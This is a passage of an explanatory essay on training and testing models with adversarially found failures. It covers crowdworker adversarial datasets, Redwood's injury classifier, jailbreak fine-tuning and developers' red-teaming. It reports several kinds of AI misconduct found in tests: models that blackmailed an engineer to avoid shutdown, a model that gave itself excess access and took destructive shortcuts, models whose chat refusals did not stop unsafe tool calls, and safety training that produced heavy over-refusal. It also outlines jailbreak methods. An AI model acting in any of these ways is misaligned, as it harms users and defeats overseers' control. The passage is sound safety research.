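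These counts are enough to calculate simple importance weights, although the study did not use any. If the ordinary questions represent deployment, a "when" question should get a weight of 148/103, or about 1.4, in the attempts set and 148/50, or about 3, in the fooling set. This might work reasonably well for the attempts set. In the fooling set, it would restore the number of "when" questions but not the ones BERT answered correctly, because that set contains only questions that BERT got wrong.

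### A stronger model to fool

If people keep only the questions that fool a model, a stronger model makes the selection stricter. In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) asked crowdworkers to write such questions and kept only the successful ones. The crowdworkers fooled BiDAF, which predates BERT, in 59.4% of their attempts, BERT in 47.1% and RoBERTa in 44.0%.

They then trained RoBERTa on 10,000 questions from each collection, or on 10,000 ordinary questions about the same passages from a standard dataset called SQuAD. The scores here are F1 scores, which give partial credit when an answer shares words with the correct one:

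| Training questions | Ordinary SQuAD questions | Natural Questions | Questions that fooled RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.8 | 62.8 | 22.1 |
| Fooled BiDAF | 80.0 | 66.9 | 39.9 |
| Fooled BERT | 75.1 | 63.6 | 38.8 |
| Fooled RoBERTa | 72.1 | 61.6 | 41.0 |

Training on the questions that fooled BiDAF gave nearly all the improvement on hard questions and lowered the score on ordinary ones by only 2.8 points. It even raised the score on Natural Questions, a set of questions that people had typed into a search engine. Bartolo and colleagues point out that ordinary data is the limiting case, where the model answers every question wrongly and so every question qualifies. A weak model's failures are therefore closer to a random sample than a strong model's.

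Bad labels may explain part of the loss. Other people could answer 88.0% of the held-out questions that fooled BiDAF, but only 82.6% of those that fooled RoBERTa. The researchers removed unanswerable questions from the test sets but checked the training questions only by reviewing samples of each worker's output. A worker can easily "fool" a good model with a question whose answer is wrong or ambiguous, so some of these questions probably remained in the training data.

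Other failures were specific to one training run. A BERT model retrained on the same data with a different random seed correctly answered 19.7% of the validation questions on which the original had scored zero. For RoBERTa the figure was 15.7%.

A model may also be too limited to learn from its failures. When BiDAF trained only on questions it had answered wrongly, it scored 20.9 on ordinary questions, compared with 54.3 after training on ordinary questions. On new questions of the kind it had answered wrongly, it scored 11.6, compared with 15.7 after ordinary training.

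### Reporting only missed offences

In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) started with a BERT model trained to detect offensive messages on about 115,000 Wikipedia discussion comments. Crowdworkers then wrote messages that they considered offensive but the classifier marked as safe. The researchers collected 1,000 of these in each of three rounds and retrained the classifier after every round. For comparison, other workers wrote 3,000 offensive messages without a model to test them against. In both cases, the researchers added nine safe messages from friendly conversations for every offensive one and kept the Wikipedia comments in the training data.

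These are the F1 scores for detecting offensive messages, which here combine precision (the share of flagged messages that really are offensive) and recall (the share of offensive messages that the classifier flags):

| Test messages | Before new training | Ordinary data | Adversarial data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written to fool a classifier | 0 | 41.8 | 67.6 |
| Ordinary offensive messages | 68.1 | 88.0 | 83.7 |
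| Wikipedia comments | 83.3 | 82.1 | 78.0 |

On Wikipedia comments, adversarial training raised recall from 81.5% to 86.1% but lowered precision from 85.3% to 71.4%. For every 1,000 offensive comments, the classifier caught 861 instead of 815, but it flagged about 346 harmless comments instead of 141. It behaved much like the cautious model in the 10,000-prompt example, which fixed failures on tricky prompts by refusing more of the ordinary ones.

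The workers could report only missed offences, not false alarms, but this can't fully explain the loss of precision, because the ordinary data also contained only offensive messages and precision with that data fell only to 82.2%. The adversarial messages were harder to tell from harmless ones. Only 2.6% of those from the first round contained profanity, compared with 18.2% of the ordinary ones, and they more often contained the word "not". The safe messages were friendly small talk in both cases, so the training data contained many subtle offences and probably few harmless messages that resembled them. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later faced the same trade-off with a classifier for descriptions of injury.

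Dinan and colleagues weighted the new data against the Wikipedia comments, but they tuned the weight for performance on held-out messages of the new kind, not to match deployment.

The researchers also found that a falling success rate can be misleading. Workers' average score for fooling the classifier dropped from 4.56 out of 5 in the first round to 1.6 in the third, which suggested that few weaknesses were left. But the average rose to 2.89 against the final classifier when workers could write replies within a conversation, where context can make a harmless sentence offensive.

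### Twenty rounds of collection

One or three rounds may be too few to judge the method. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) ran 20 rounds in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*. Their task was natural language inference, which means deciding whether a given sentence follows from a passage. To make 20 rounds feasible, they used only ten passages, from old books. In each round, crowdworkers wrote 550 sentences without a model, 550 to fool a fixed model and 550 to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round. About 7,000 sentences of each type remained after other workers checked the labels.

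The researchers trained RoBERTa on the data up to each round and tested it on about 1,000 sentences that they and other specialists had written without a model. Training on ordinary data gave the highest accuracy for the first four rounds, but that accuracy then levelled off. After 20 rounds, models trained on data collected against the updated model made 26% fewer errors than those trained on ordinary data. The best model reached 84.4% accuracy, compared with 93.2% for people.

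Updating the model changes which mistakes are worth looking for. Suppose a model can't count and is also confused by sarcasm, and workers find the counting errors first. They can keep earning bonuses with counting questions until the researchers retrain the model and it learns to count. Then they have to find another weakness, such as sarcasm. Over many rounds, the training set could cover faults that nobody would have looked for while easier ones were available.

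The data fit this explanation. Workers' success rate stayed roughly constant against the fixed model and fell against the updated one. On a scale from 0 to 100, the similarity between a sentence and its closest match in the same dataset averaged 41.2 for ordinary data, 41.9 for the fixed model and 39.5 for the updated model. By this measure, sentences written against the fixed model were more repetitive than ordinary ones and those written against the updated model were more varied, though both differences are small.

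Adversarial writing also removed some accidental clues to the label. A model that saw only the sentence, and not the passage it was about, guessed the label correctly 75.4% of the time in the ordinary data but only about 69% to 70% of the time in either adversarial dataset. Such clues probably helped the model in the loop answer correctly, so writers trying to fool it had a reason to avoid them.

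When the researchers trained a newer model, ALBERT, on each full dataset, it reached 83.1% with ordinary data, 84.6% with data written to fool the fixed model and 85.8% with data written to fool the updated model. Just over half of the improvement came from having a model to fool, even without updating it.

The results apply mainly to the ten passages, since the test sentences were about the same passages as the training sentences. On two standard test sets on other material, models trained on any of the three kinds of data were about as accurate as the starting model. Wallace and colleagues also kept the attempts that failed to fool the model, as in Kaushik and colleagues' attempts set. Their experiment therefore supports asking people to look for failures over many rounds, but it did not test training on failures alone.

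### Limits on repeated rounds

Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, analysed what happens when every round adds only failures. In their model, people can find all of the current model's errors. Each round does the following:

1. Train a model whose error on the current mix of data is at most ε.
2. Collect the inputs that this model gets wrong.
3. Combine these in equal shares with the starting data and the errors from earlier rounds.

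If the starting data match deployment and some model gets everything right, the first model has an error of at most ε. Its errors make up half of the second mix, and the second model's error on that mix is also at most ε, so the second model is wrong on at most a share 2ε of the first model's errors. The two models are therefore both wrong on the same cases in at most ε × 2ε = 2ε² of deployment. The same reasoning gives at most 3ε² for the first and third models and 6ε² for the second and third. A majority vote of the three is wrong only when at least two of them are, so its error is at most the sum of these bounds, 11ε². If ε is 1%, the vote is wrong at most 0.11% of the time.

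Further rounds do not improve this guarantee in general. Each of the equal shares shrinks as rounds are added. With 20 shares and an ε of 5%, a model could get every input in one share wrong and still meet the training target, even if that share is the original data. Shirali and colleagues prove that for any number of rounds and any mixing proportions, there are problems on which the error stays on the order of ε². Progress also stalled after a few rounds in their simulations on two popular datasets. A more complicated design, which repeats the whole process and combines the resulting models, can reduce the error to the order of ε³.

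Wrong labels make training on failures worse, because a search for disagreements between model and label also finds inputs that the model got right. Suppose 100 of 10,000 labels are wrong, and the model answers those 100 inputs correctly but makes 400 real mistakes elsewhere. The search finds 500 cases, 20% of them mislabelled. If training reduces the real mistakes to 50, two-thirds of the remaining disagreements are mislabelled. As the model improves, human labelling errors make up a growing share of a failures-only dataset.

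Wallace and colleagues avoided much of this by having at least three workers check each label and by keeping examples that the model got right. Shirali and colleagues' limit is also a worst case, so all 20 rounds could still be useful on a particular task, but a developer can't count on that.

### Mixing old and new data

Keeping ordinary examples in the training set is a simple way to protect ordinary performance. Bartolo and colleagues added all 87,599 SQuAD training questions to their adversarial ones. RoBERTa trained on the combined set scored between 86.5 and 86.7 on ordinary SQuAD questions, whichever model the workers had fooled, compared with 86.3 when trained on SQuAD alone. The losses of up to 10.7 points disappeared, and the score on questions that fooled RoBERTa rose from 26.7 to as much as 45.9.

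*Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) reports the same result for natural language inference, after three rounds of writing examples against increasingly strong models. RoBERTa trained only on the adversarial data scored 83.5% on SNLI, an older dataset. It scored 92.6% when the training set also included older data, the same as when it was trained on two older datasets and no adversarial data. The adversarial dataset was much smaller than the older ones, which could explain some of the loss, so the researchers also compared training sets of equal size. Replacing part of the older data with adversarial data left the SNLI score almost unchanged (93.2% and 93.3%) and raised accuracy on the first round's adversarial examples from 48.0% to 73.3%.

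In both studies, the ordinary test examples came from the same source as the ordinary examples in the mix. Kaushik and colleagues found that mixing protected performance on that kind of data and did much less for other data. They combined each of their three sets with 23,100 questions from Natural Questions. RoBERTa then scored between 72.6% and 73.0% on held-out questions from that source, whichever set was used. On the 12 outside datasets, it averaged 46.6% when trained on the Natural Questions examples alone. Adding ordinary questions raised this average to 47.7% and adding attempts raised it to 47.0%, but adding the fooling set lowered it to 42.2%.

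In another comparison of equal-sized training sets, Nie and colleagues found confirmed failures much more valuable than the remaining examples, which seems to contradict Kaushik and colleagues. But their test set also consists entirely of confirmed failures, and nobody had checked the labels of the remaining training examples. Neither problem affects the comparison on the 12 outside datasets.

### Why the results differ

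The studies disagree less than their headline findings suggest. This table compares their results on test inputs that nobody wrote to fool a model:

| Study | Attempts kept | Rounds | Result of using adversarial data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaushik and colleagues, fooling set | Successes only | 1 | 6.5 points lower on ordinary questions |
| Kaushik and colleagues, attempts set | All | 1 | 1.9 points lower on ordinary questions |
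| Bartolo and colleagues | Successes only | 1 | 2.8 to 10.7 points lower on SQuAD, no loss after mixing |
| Dinan and colleagues | Successes only | 3 | 4.1 points lower on Wikipedia comments, despite mixing |
| Nie and colleagues | All | 3 | No loss on older datasets after mixing |
| Wallace and colleagues | All | 20 | 26% fewer errors on the same passages, no gain elsewhere |

The number of rounds explains part of the pattern. Ordinary data was also ahead early in Wallace and colleagues' experiment, which agrees with the result of Kaushik and colleagues' single round. But data collected against a fixed model eventually overtook ordinary data too, so the amount of data must also matter. Wallace and colleagues had about 140 checked sentences per passage by the end of the fourth round, while Kaushik and colleagues' training sets had about three questions per passage. People keep using a deployed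 model on new material, so its developer probably has closer to three examples per topic than 140.

Whether the researchers kept failed attempts seems at least as important, and only Kaushik and colleagues isolated this factor. *Models in the Loop* (2021), a later question-answering study, is consistent with their finding. The study paid workers a bonus for fooling a model but also kept the questions that didn't fool it, and it reports considerable benefits over ordinary collection.

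Much of the remaining variation in results comes from the choice of test set. Nearly all the clear gains were on adversarial questions or on passages that were also in the training data. The main exception is a 4.1-point gain on Natural Questions from training on questions that fooled BiDAF, the weakest of the models.

### No importance weights

None of these experiments used importance weights, and no later study of human adversarial writers appears to have done so. Kaushik and colleagues' design would suit such a test because it includes ordinary questions and unsuccessful attempts about the same passages. A classifier could estimate a weight for each attempt by comparing the attempts with the ordinary questions. The weights would be useful if they closed the 1.9-point gap on ordinary questions without losing the 5.1-point gain on hard ones. Byrd and Lipton's results suggest that the weights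 might have little effect if RoBERTa can fit every training question.

Most adversarial datasets lack the records needed to correct for how their examples were selected. For *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks*, Romero Diaz, Anioł and Culnan (2022) wrote 100 questions to fool a question-answering model. They skipped passages on which they expected to fail and did not record which ones, so the data don't show the topics where the model seemed strongest. One tactic was to ask for the "full location" of a story, because the model had learned to give short answers. They considered many of their successful questions unnatural. If hardly any user would ask such a question, its importance weight should be close to zero. Each successful question took a person working alone about 26 minutes.

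*Dynabench* (2021), which describes a platform for this kind of data collection, suggests offering people a bonus for finding examples on which the model is very uncertain, even if its answer is right. This would still over-sample difficult inputs, but the data would include examples the model gets right as well as ones it gets wrong.

### Later work with large language models

No study appears to have repeated the randomised comparison with people writing prompts for a current large language model. Recent work mostly automates the search for failures or the choice of examples. *Middo* (Tang, Gao and colleagues, 2025), for instance, describes a system that repeatedly selects and rewrites fine-tuning examples as the model changes, much as Wallace and colleagues' workers had to adapt to each new version.

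The measured improvement depends heavily on the test set. *Enhancing NLP Robustness and Generalization through LLM-Generated Contrast Sets* (2025) tests training on examples that a language model had edited to change the correct label. Averaged over six kinds of edit, the error rate fell from 16.8% to 9.4% on the original set of edited examples, a 44% reduction, but from 15.0% to 12.1% on a new set, a 20% reduction.

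Some evidence suggests that adversarial training need not damage a language model's general abilities. *Loyal Agents* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to protect the interests of the person it works for against an automated adversary. The model's accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics problems rose from 88.9% to 92.6%, and scores on three other benchmarks rose slightly. This was a single training run of one model, and the comparison is with the model before training, so the result does not show whether ordinary examples would have done as well. Mathematics scores also would not reveal the kind of harm that Dinan and colleagues found, where a classifier flagged too many harmless messages.

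*Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) attributes the weaknesses that remain after adversarial training to poor coverage. Models trained on small, fixed sets of harmful prompts still fail when someone puts a harmful request into the past tense or translates it. The paper proposes having another model generate a wide variety of prompts that could lead to harmful responses, so that the training loss better approximates the average loss over all harmful prompts. Importance weighting has a similar aim, but its target distribution is all the inputs a model receives in deployment, not just harmful prompts. How often the model refuses ordinary requests would still depend on the other examples in the training set.

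## Reports from safety training on failures reviewers found

The best-documented case of safety training on failures that people went looking for is a classifier at Redwood Research. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, wanted a story generator that would never write an injury to a character. They used injuries as a stand-in for catastrophic failures, which a developer cannot accept even once. One language model read three sentences of a story and wrote a fourth. A smaller model, the classifier, scored the new sentence for the chance that it introduced a physical injury, and the system discarded sentences that scored above a threshold.

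### Redwood's injury classifier

The researchers first trained the classifier on labelled fan fiction, then attacked it in three rounds. In the first, contractors wrote and submitted snippets that they believed described an injury but that the classifier scored below 5%. In the second, the language model GPT-3 paraphrased these snippets, and the researchers kept only those the classifier still accepted. In the third, contractors rewrote snippets with a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the score and suggested replacements that would lower it. After each round, the researchers trained a new classifier on everything collected so far.

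| Source | Examples | Labelled injurious |
|---|---|---|
| Random test data | 100,033 | 2.4% |
| Initial training data | 166,210 | 10% |
| Manual attacks | 1,492 | 46% |
| Paraphrased attacks | 12,514 | 21% |
| Tool-assisted attacks | 4,904 | 62% |

The researchers picked stories for the initial training data in which injuries were more likely. They did not select the test data for injuries, so the test data are the closest thing to a deployment distribution.

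The attack figures are surprisingly low for collections of failures. Contractors were supposed to submit only injuries, yet other people judged more than half of the manual attacks not to be injurious. The paraphrases show how selecting on outcome can go wrong. The classifier can accept a paraphrase because it misses the injury or because the paraphrase no longer describes one, and the second was evidently more common. If the researchers had assumed that every accepted paraphrase was a failure, nearly four in five of those labels would have been wrong. They avoided this by having people label all the attack examples.

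The harmless attack examples may even have helped keep Redwood's classifier from flagging too much harmless text. Dinan and colleagues' classifier came to flag too many harmless comments, probably because its training data lacked harmless comments that looked harmful. Redwood's data contained thousands of harmless snippets that people had written or rewritten to look like descriptions of injuries.

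### How far the attacks shifted the training mix

Attack examples replaced randomly chosen initial ones, so the training set stayed at 166,210 examples. By the end, the 18,910 attack examples made up about 11% of the set but had raised the share of injurious snippets only from 10% to about 12.7%. The researchers also repeated injurious snippets up to five times, which could raise their share to 42%.

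Compared with the random test data, injurious snippets then counted up to 29 times as heavily as harmless ones in training. Without any attack examples, the factor would have been 22, so most of the difference from deployment frequencies came from the researchers' choice of stories and the repetition, both of which they controlled and recorded.

Counting injuries 29 times as heavily makes the odds that a well-fitted classifier assigns to an injury about 29 times as high, but a suitable threshold can cancel this effect. Ziegler and colleagues chose their threshold using unselected sentences from the generator. They took the lowest one at which readers liked the filtered stories about as much as unfiltered ones, which was near 0.2%. However, a threshold cannot correct the mix within the injurious examples, such as an excess of subtle injuries over obvious ones.

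Training on attacks made the classifier's failures harder to find. Contractors working without the tool needed 20 minutes on average to beat the first classifier and 44 minutes to beat the last. With the tool, the time rose from 13 minutes to 26. Later classifiers also caught more of the attacks aimed at earlier ones. Attacks on the final classifier worked nearly as well on its predecessors, so they probably shared most of its remaining weaknesses.

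Performance on random test data barely changed. The first classifier missed 2 of 2,447 injuries, the second missed 3, and the last two missed 2 each, differences too small to rank them. All four rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences, which was acceptable because the generator could write another sentence. A chatbot that refused a quarter of its harmless requests would be close to useless, so the result is weak evidence about over-refusal in language models.

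### Redwood's reassessment

The team later wrote that its first public account had been too positive. It had hoped to build a system in which no one could find a failure, and it fell well short. The classifiers still missed injuries in random samples, and training on attacks had not lowered the rate of misses. After publication, one researcher used the rewriting tool for about 40 minutes and produced a completion in which a character's eyes explode and he dies. The classifier scored the chance of an injury at 0.10%, below the threshold.

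The researchers traced part of the problem to their instructions. They had told contractors to get the score as low as possible while keeping the snippet injurious, and the easiest way to do this was to write about injuries so indirect that they hardly counted. The training data therefore contained few of the blatant failures that mattered most. A bonus for severity might have changed that, because the contractors, like the crowdworkers in the experiments, looked for what was rewarded.

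They also regretted retraining the model only once while collecting the tool-assisted attacks. Many contractors had found a simple tactic and kept using it. Wallace and colleagues discouraged this with 20 rounds of retraining.

The team suspected that much of the measured improvement came from the classifier learning to recognise the style of the attacks. It could then flag anything that looked like a contractor's rewrite without getting better at identifying injuries. A recognisable style would also make estimated importance weights unreliable.

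A follow-up check found that the classifier had barely learned the attack examples. At an ordinary cutoff of 50%, it marked more than 99% of the held-out tool-assisted rewrites as harmless, although people had labelled most of them injurious. The team blamed the small size of its models. Unlike Byrd and Lipton's networks, these classifiers could not fit every training example, so giving the attack examples more weight would probably have had a lasting effect and somewhat worsened performance on ordinary stories.

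### When safety data teach a model to refuse too much

In the earlier medicines example, training only on a model's failures could teach it to refuse a whole topic. Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) tested something close to this in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*. Their prompts were jailbreaks, which put a harmful request inside something like a role-play to get the model to answer it.

The researchers had Llama-3-8B-Instruct answer each of 5,000 jailbreaks 64 times. Three automated judges voted on whether each answer was harmful. The model never gave a harmful answer to 2,607 of the prompts and always gave one to 5. The researchers dropped both groups, which left 2,388 prompts on which it sometimes failed. They paired each of these with one of the model's own safe answers and fine-tuned the model on either the hardest half or a random half. In two further runs, they alternated these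 prompts with an equal number of harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks, paired with helpful answers.

| Training data | Harmful answers to jailbreaks | Refusals: harmless but jailbreak-like | Refusals: plain harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% |
| Plain harmless prompts only | 12.8% | 32.4% | 4.7% |
| Hardest half | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% |
| Random half | 3.1% | 78.6% | 35.7% |
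| Hardest half, mixed 1:1 | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% |
| Random half, mixed 1:1 | 7.9% | 30.0% | 16.7% |

Fine-tuning on plain harmless prompts changed little, so the attack data caused most of the over-refusal. The effect was even stronger in a smaller model with 3 billion parameters, which refused 90.0% of the harmless jailbreak-like prompts and 55.1% of the plain ones after training on its hardest half of the examples.

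How bad this is depends on how common each kind of prompt is in deployment. Suppose that of 10,000 prompts, 100 are jailbreaks, 400 are harmless but look like jailbreaks, and the rest are plain. Training the larger model on the hardest half alone would prevent about 9 harmful answers and add about 2,860 needless refusals, or roughly 300 for every harmful answer prevented. With mixing, it would prevent about 6 and add about 1,040, or roughly 160 for each. A developer might accept that many needless refusals to prevent instructions for a weapon, but probably not to prevent rude jokes.

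Keeping failed attempts helped in Kaushik and colleagues' experiment but probably would not have helped here, because the right response to the 2,607 jailbreaks that never worked is also to withhold the harmful answer. The unmixed training sets lacked harmless prompts. Even the mixed sets contained no plain harmless prompts, and the larger model still refused those more than three times as often as before.

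Selection on outcome also affected the harmless prompts. To get a helpful answer to train on, the researchers had the model answer each harmless prompt four times and dropped the prompt if it refused every time. This removed about 9% of the prompts, but the model refused 17.5% of the time overall, so those prompts accounted for about half of its refusals. The training data therefore left out the prompts where over-refusal was worst. Instead of dropping them, the researchers could have had people write the answers.

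Gupta and colleagues emphasise that choosing the hardest prompts reduced harmful answers from 7.9% to 5.1% within the mixed runs. Choosing them also raised refusals of harmless prompts that resembled jailbreaks from 30.0% to 49.0%. The smaller model showed the same pattern. Harder examples seem mainly to have made the models more cautious, so a developer might have got a similar result by training on random failures and fewer harmless prompts.

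Adding more safety data does not always make a model safer either. *DataRx* (2026) fine-tuned two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on school mathematics problems mixed with varying shares of safety examples. Better safety generally came with more needless refusals. With one source of safety data, a small number of examples made attacks succeed much less often, but adding more sometimes raised the success rate again. With another source, safety got worse as the share increased. The paper suggests that narrow coverage may explain the first result and noisy examples the second. Either explanation would be consistent with the theory, but comparing shares does not test them.

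Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, lists refusals as a case where individually harmless training examples can together produce bad behaviour, unless the examples of refusing and complying are varied and properly balanced. In one such case, Claude models began refusing too many requests for help with AI safety research. Anthropic traced this to an imbalance between existing safety datasets, which made the model refuse prompts with certain stylistic features. It showed that these features caused the refusals, then corrected the imbalance without adding training data about AI safety research.

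This resembles weighting by category, except that Anthropic first had to discover the category by experiment. The category was defined by style, so a reviewer sorting prompts by topic would probably have missed it.

### Safe in chat, unsafe with tools

Training examples can also leave out a form of task. A language model works as an agent when it can use tools, for example to send email or change files. When Anthropic tested Claude 4 models as agents in fictional dilemmas, the models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this largely to safety training that consisted almost entirely of chat without tools. Such training had been enough when people mostly used models for chat.

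If gaps in the training data fully explained the behaviour, training on situations like the tests should have fixed it there. The researchers generated thousands of similar dilemmas, kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model behaved well, and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on them. They then changed only how the responses were written. Finally, they tried a very different dataset, in which a user faces the dilemma and the model gives advice in an ordinary chat.

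| Training data | Misaligned actions in the tests |
|---|---|
| No additional training | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, responses that reason about ethics | about 3% |
| The same, with nearly three times as much data | about 1% |
| Chat advice on users' dilemmas | about 1% |
| Chat advice, without the final rewriting of responses | 19% |

The advice dataset contained no tool use and was 1/28 the size of the largest set of dilemmas similar to the test's, yet it worked as well and did better on a broader automated audit. How the responses were written mattered more than whether the inputs resembled the test.

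This is consistent with the theory of importance weights, which requires coverage only for estimating a model's average loss. A model that has learned something general can still behave well on inputs missing from its training data. Researchers have to test whether it has, because importance weights can't determine this.

A more direct test of the coverage explanation had a smaller effect. The researchers added tool descriptions and more varied instructions to chat-based safety training, although the tasks never required the tools. Misbehaviour in the agentic tests fell somewhat faster during training. The coverage explanation is plausible, but the improvement from better responses suggests that the original problem was partly due to response quality.

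Claude Sonnet 4.5, which trained on dilemmas similar to the tests, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. But in situations unlike its training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on those dilemmas. The two models differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the case of a reviewer who fixes every failure they can find and leaves the rest. After progress on the original blackmail tests, Anthropic explored a wider range of simulated deployments and again found concerning behaviour.

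Other researchers have directly measured the gap between what models say and what they do. *Mind the GAP* (2026) looks for cases in which a model refuses a request in text but carries it out anyway through a tool, for example by running a query that retrieves patients' records. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) compares chat with tool use on 2,304 prompts and five models, and finds that a model's refusal rate in chat was a poor guide to its safety with tools. In some cases, models made unsafe tool calls for 66% of the requests they had refused in chat.

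The internal signal that accompanies refusals in chat was weaker in four of the five models when they were choosing an action. Restoring the signal reversed only a minority of the unsafe calls in four of the models, usually by removing the call rather than making it safer. So strengthening the refusals already learned in chat training probably isn't enough to close the gap. Both papers document the gap, but neither varied the training data, so they don't show that chat-only training caused it.

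Chats and agent tasks can share a topic, which makes gaps in coverage hard for a reviewer to see. A log might contain hundreds of probes about medical records, and weighting by topic would treat that topic as well covered. But if all the probes were chats, the log would contain no information about how the model behaves as an agent with access to a hospital database. Reviewers therefore need to record the form of each task as well as its topic.

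### How developers use the failures they find

Anthropic does not simply add audit failures to the training set. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes three separate sets of data, modelled on the usual division into training, validation and test data:

- Audits and monitoring of real use serve as the test set. Developers do not train on them directly or use them to choose between fixes.
- When these turn up a problem, developers build a small, fixed test that reproduces it, and use that to compare possible fixes.
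- The training data for the fix come from a third source.

Anthropic considers it reasonable to fix simple faults, such as refusing the wrong requests, by adding examples of the right behaviour on the same kind of prompt. For subtler faults, such as blackmail, it first looks for the cause. Finding a fix for blackmail took several months. It has deliberately left some problems alone, including unwanted whistleblowing, because it had not studied them enough to be confident in a fix.

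During early internal use, Mythos Preview sometimes gave itself more access than it should have or took destructive shortcuts. Anthropic added new tasks to its reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that scores well. These tasks provoked and penalised such actions. Some began after the misbehaviour had already happened, so that the model would learn to admit it and avoid making things worse. The developers did not try to copy the situations in which employees had seen the failures. They believe poor coverage in the original training was an important cause of them.

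In this arrangement, the reviewer's selection rule affects training less directly, because the reviewer's examples, with their odd proportions, stay out of the training set. But the reviewer's findings still determine which problems get new data, and the developer will not fix a kind of failure that no audit or monitor detects. The developer also still has to choose proportions when deciding how much of the new data to add.

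Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 reports that tests found weaknesses in child safety. Anthropic dealt with most of them by changing the standing instructions for its chat product, and it planned to address the weaknesses when training future models.

OpenAI uses the failures more directly. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes adding attacks from an automated red-teamer to the wide range of capability and safety tasks used to train GPT-5.6, and holding back other attacks and whole kinds of task for testing. The researchers also checked for over-refusal. In the tasks with hidden malicious instructions, the model had to finish its original job as well as resist the attack, so it could not succeed by refusing everything.

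Anthropic and OpenAI give no mixing proportions in these descriptions of training and mention no importance weights. Anthropic mentions balance and diversity, and OpenAI mentions including attacks among other tasks. Anthropic also removed some training details from its public report to protect intellectual property, so it may use weights that it does not disclose. Redwood published far more, including the number of examples from each source, the share labelled injurious and the rule for repeating them, but the selection probabilities of its contractors' snippets remain unknown.

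## Estimating failure rates from examples reviewers chose

Importance weights can help a developer estimate how often a finished model fails, even if the developer never trains with them. A large network may end up ignoring the weights on its training examples because it can fit all of them. This problem does not arise in testing, where the model stays fixed and the weights only have to correct the sample. If the test examples are new to the model, there is also no overfitting to offset the sampling bias. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, therefore consider this bias far more harmful in testing than in training.

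### Active testing

Kossen and colleagues start with a fixed model, a pool of unlabelled test inputs and a limited budget for labels. Their method repeats these steps:

1. Train a second model, the surrogate, to predict the right answer to each input.
2. Use the surrogate to predict the tested model's loss. If the tested model answers "harmless" and the surrogate gives that answer a 70% chance of being right, the expected loss is 0.3.
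3. Draw an input with probability proportional to its expected loss, but never below a set minimum, and record the probability.
4. Have a person label the input, and multiply the loss by its LURE weight.

Because the probabilities are recorded, a poor surrogate makes the estimate noisier but does not bias it. The tested model could be its own surrogate, but its answers would then be checked against its own predictions, so its confident mistakes would appear likely to be correct. For one image classifier trained on only 250 examples, using the classifier as its own surrogate gave less precise estimates than random sampling. The best surrogate for that classifier was a random forest (a collection of decision trees), which was about as accurate but made different mistakes.

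For classifiers trained on 50,000 images, active testing needed about a quarter as many labels as random sampling on the simpler datasets and about half as many on a harder one.

These savings are based on median errors, which can hide rare large ones. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 prompts look suspicious. The model fails on 330 of these and on 60 of the other 9,000, so the true failure rate is 3.9%. A tester labels 90 suspicious prompts and 10 others, then weights each group's failure rate by the group's size. In 94% of runs, none of the ten others fails and the estimate is near 3.3%. In the remaining runs, the estimate is about 12% or more. Compared with labeling 100 random prompts, this method lowers the median error from about 1.1 percentage points to about 0.7 but raises the mean squared error by about 50%. Both measures matter to a developer who will run the test only once.

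### Results with language models

*Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* reduces the computation the method needs. The surrogate is a language model that is given a few labelled examples in its prompt and needs no further training. A 7-billion-parameter surrogate could guide the testing of a model ten times larger. On four text-classification tasks, such as detecting hate speech, the median error was typically 32% lower than with random sampling.

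The method failed in one case, where a stronger surrogate chose examples from a dataset with many wrong labels. Of the 45 examples on which the tested model had the highest losses, three-quarters were mislabelled. A good surrogate predicts low losses on such examples, so it rarely selects them, and each one it does select gets a large weight. Removing the examples with the highest losses fixed the problem. Reviewers' mistakes would distort the estimate in the same way, since one wrong label on a heavily weighted ordinary prompt can change it more than dozens of wrong labels on tricky prompts.

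The same work also estimates the error from a single run by repeatedly resampling the weighted losses. Its approximate 95% intervals contained the true error 88% of the time.

The results are less encouraging when models write out their answers. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, tried two versions of LURE on four benchmarks, and neither beat random sampling. They attribute this to the weights. The surrogate sometimes gave a low selection probability to a question the tested model did poorly on, and that question's large weight then dominated the estimate. They also measured mean squared error, which counts such runs fully, and this may partly explain why their results differ from those of the earlier studies.

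Their alternative avoids separate weights for individual questions. A smaller model answers each question ten times, and the method sorts the questions into five groups by how much those answers differ in meaning. It then labels a random sample from each group and weights the groups by size. The share of a group that it labels is proportional to

√(p(1 − p)) + 0.75,

where p is the average share of the small model's answers that agree with its most common one. The square root is at most 0.5, so the expression is always between 0.75 and 1.25. Apart from rounding, a question in one group is therefore never more than 1.67 times as likely to be chosen as a question in another.

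This mild preference for hard questions reduced the number of labels needed by 15% to 28%. On a set of graduate-level science questions, 22 labels chosen this way gave the same precision as 30 random ones. These benchmarks have definite right answers, so the savings may differ for rare safety failures whose labels are open to dispute.

Reviewers could replace the surrogate by sorting a pool of logged prompts into groups by how suspicious each looks. A program would then draw at random from every group and record each prompt's probability of being drawn. The reviewers' expertise could make the estimate more precise without biasing it, but they would have to accept the program's picks, including many prompts that look dull.

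### Random samples and failed searches

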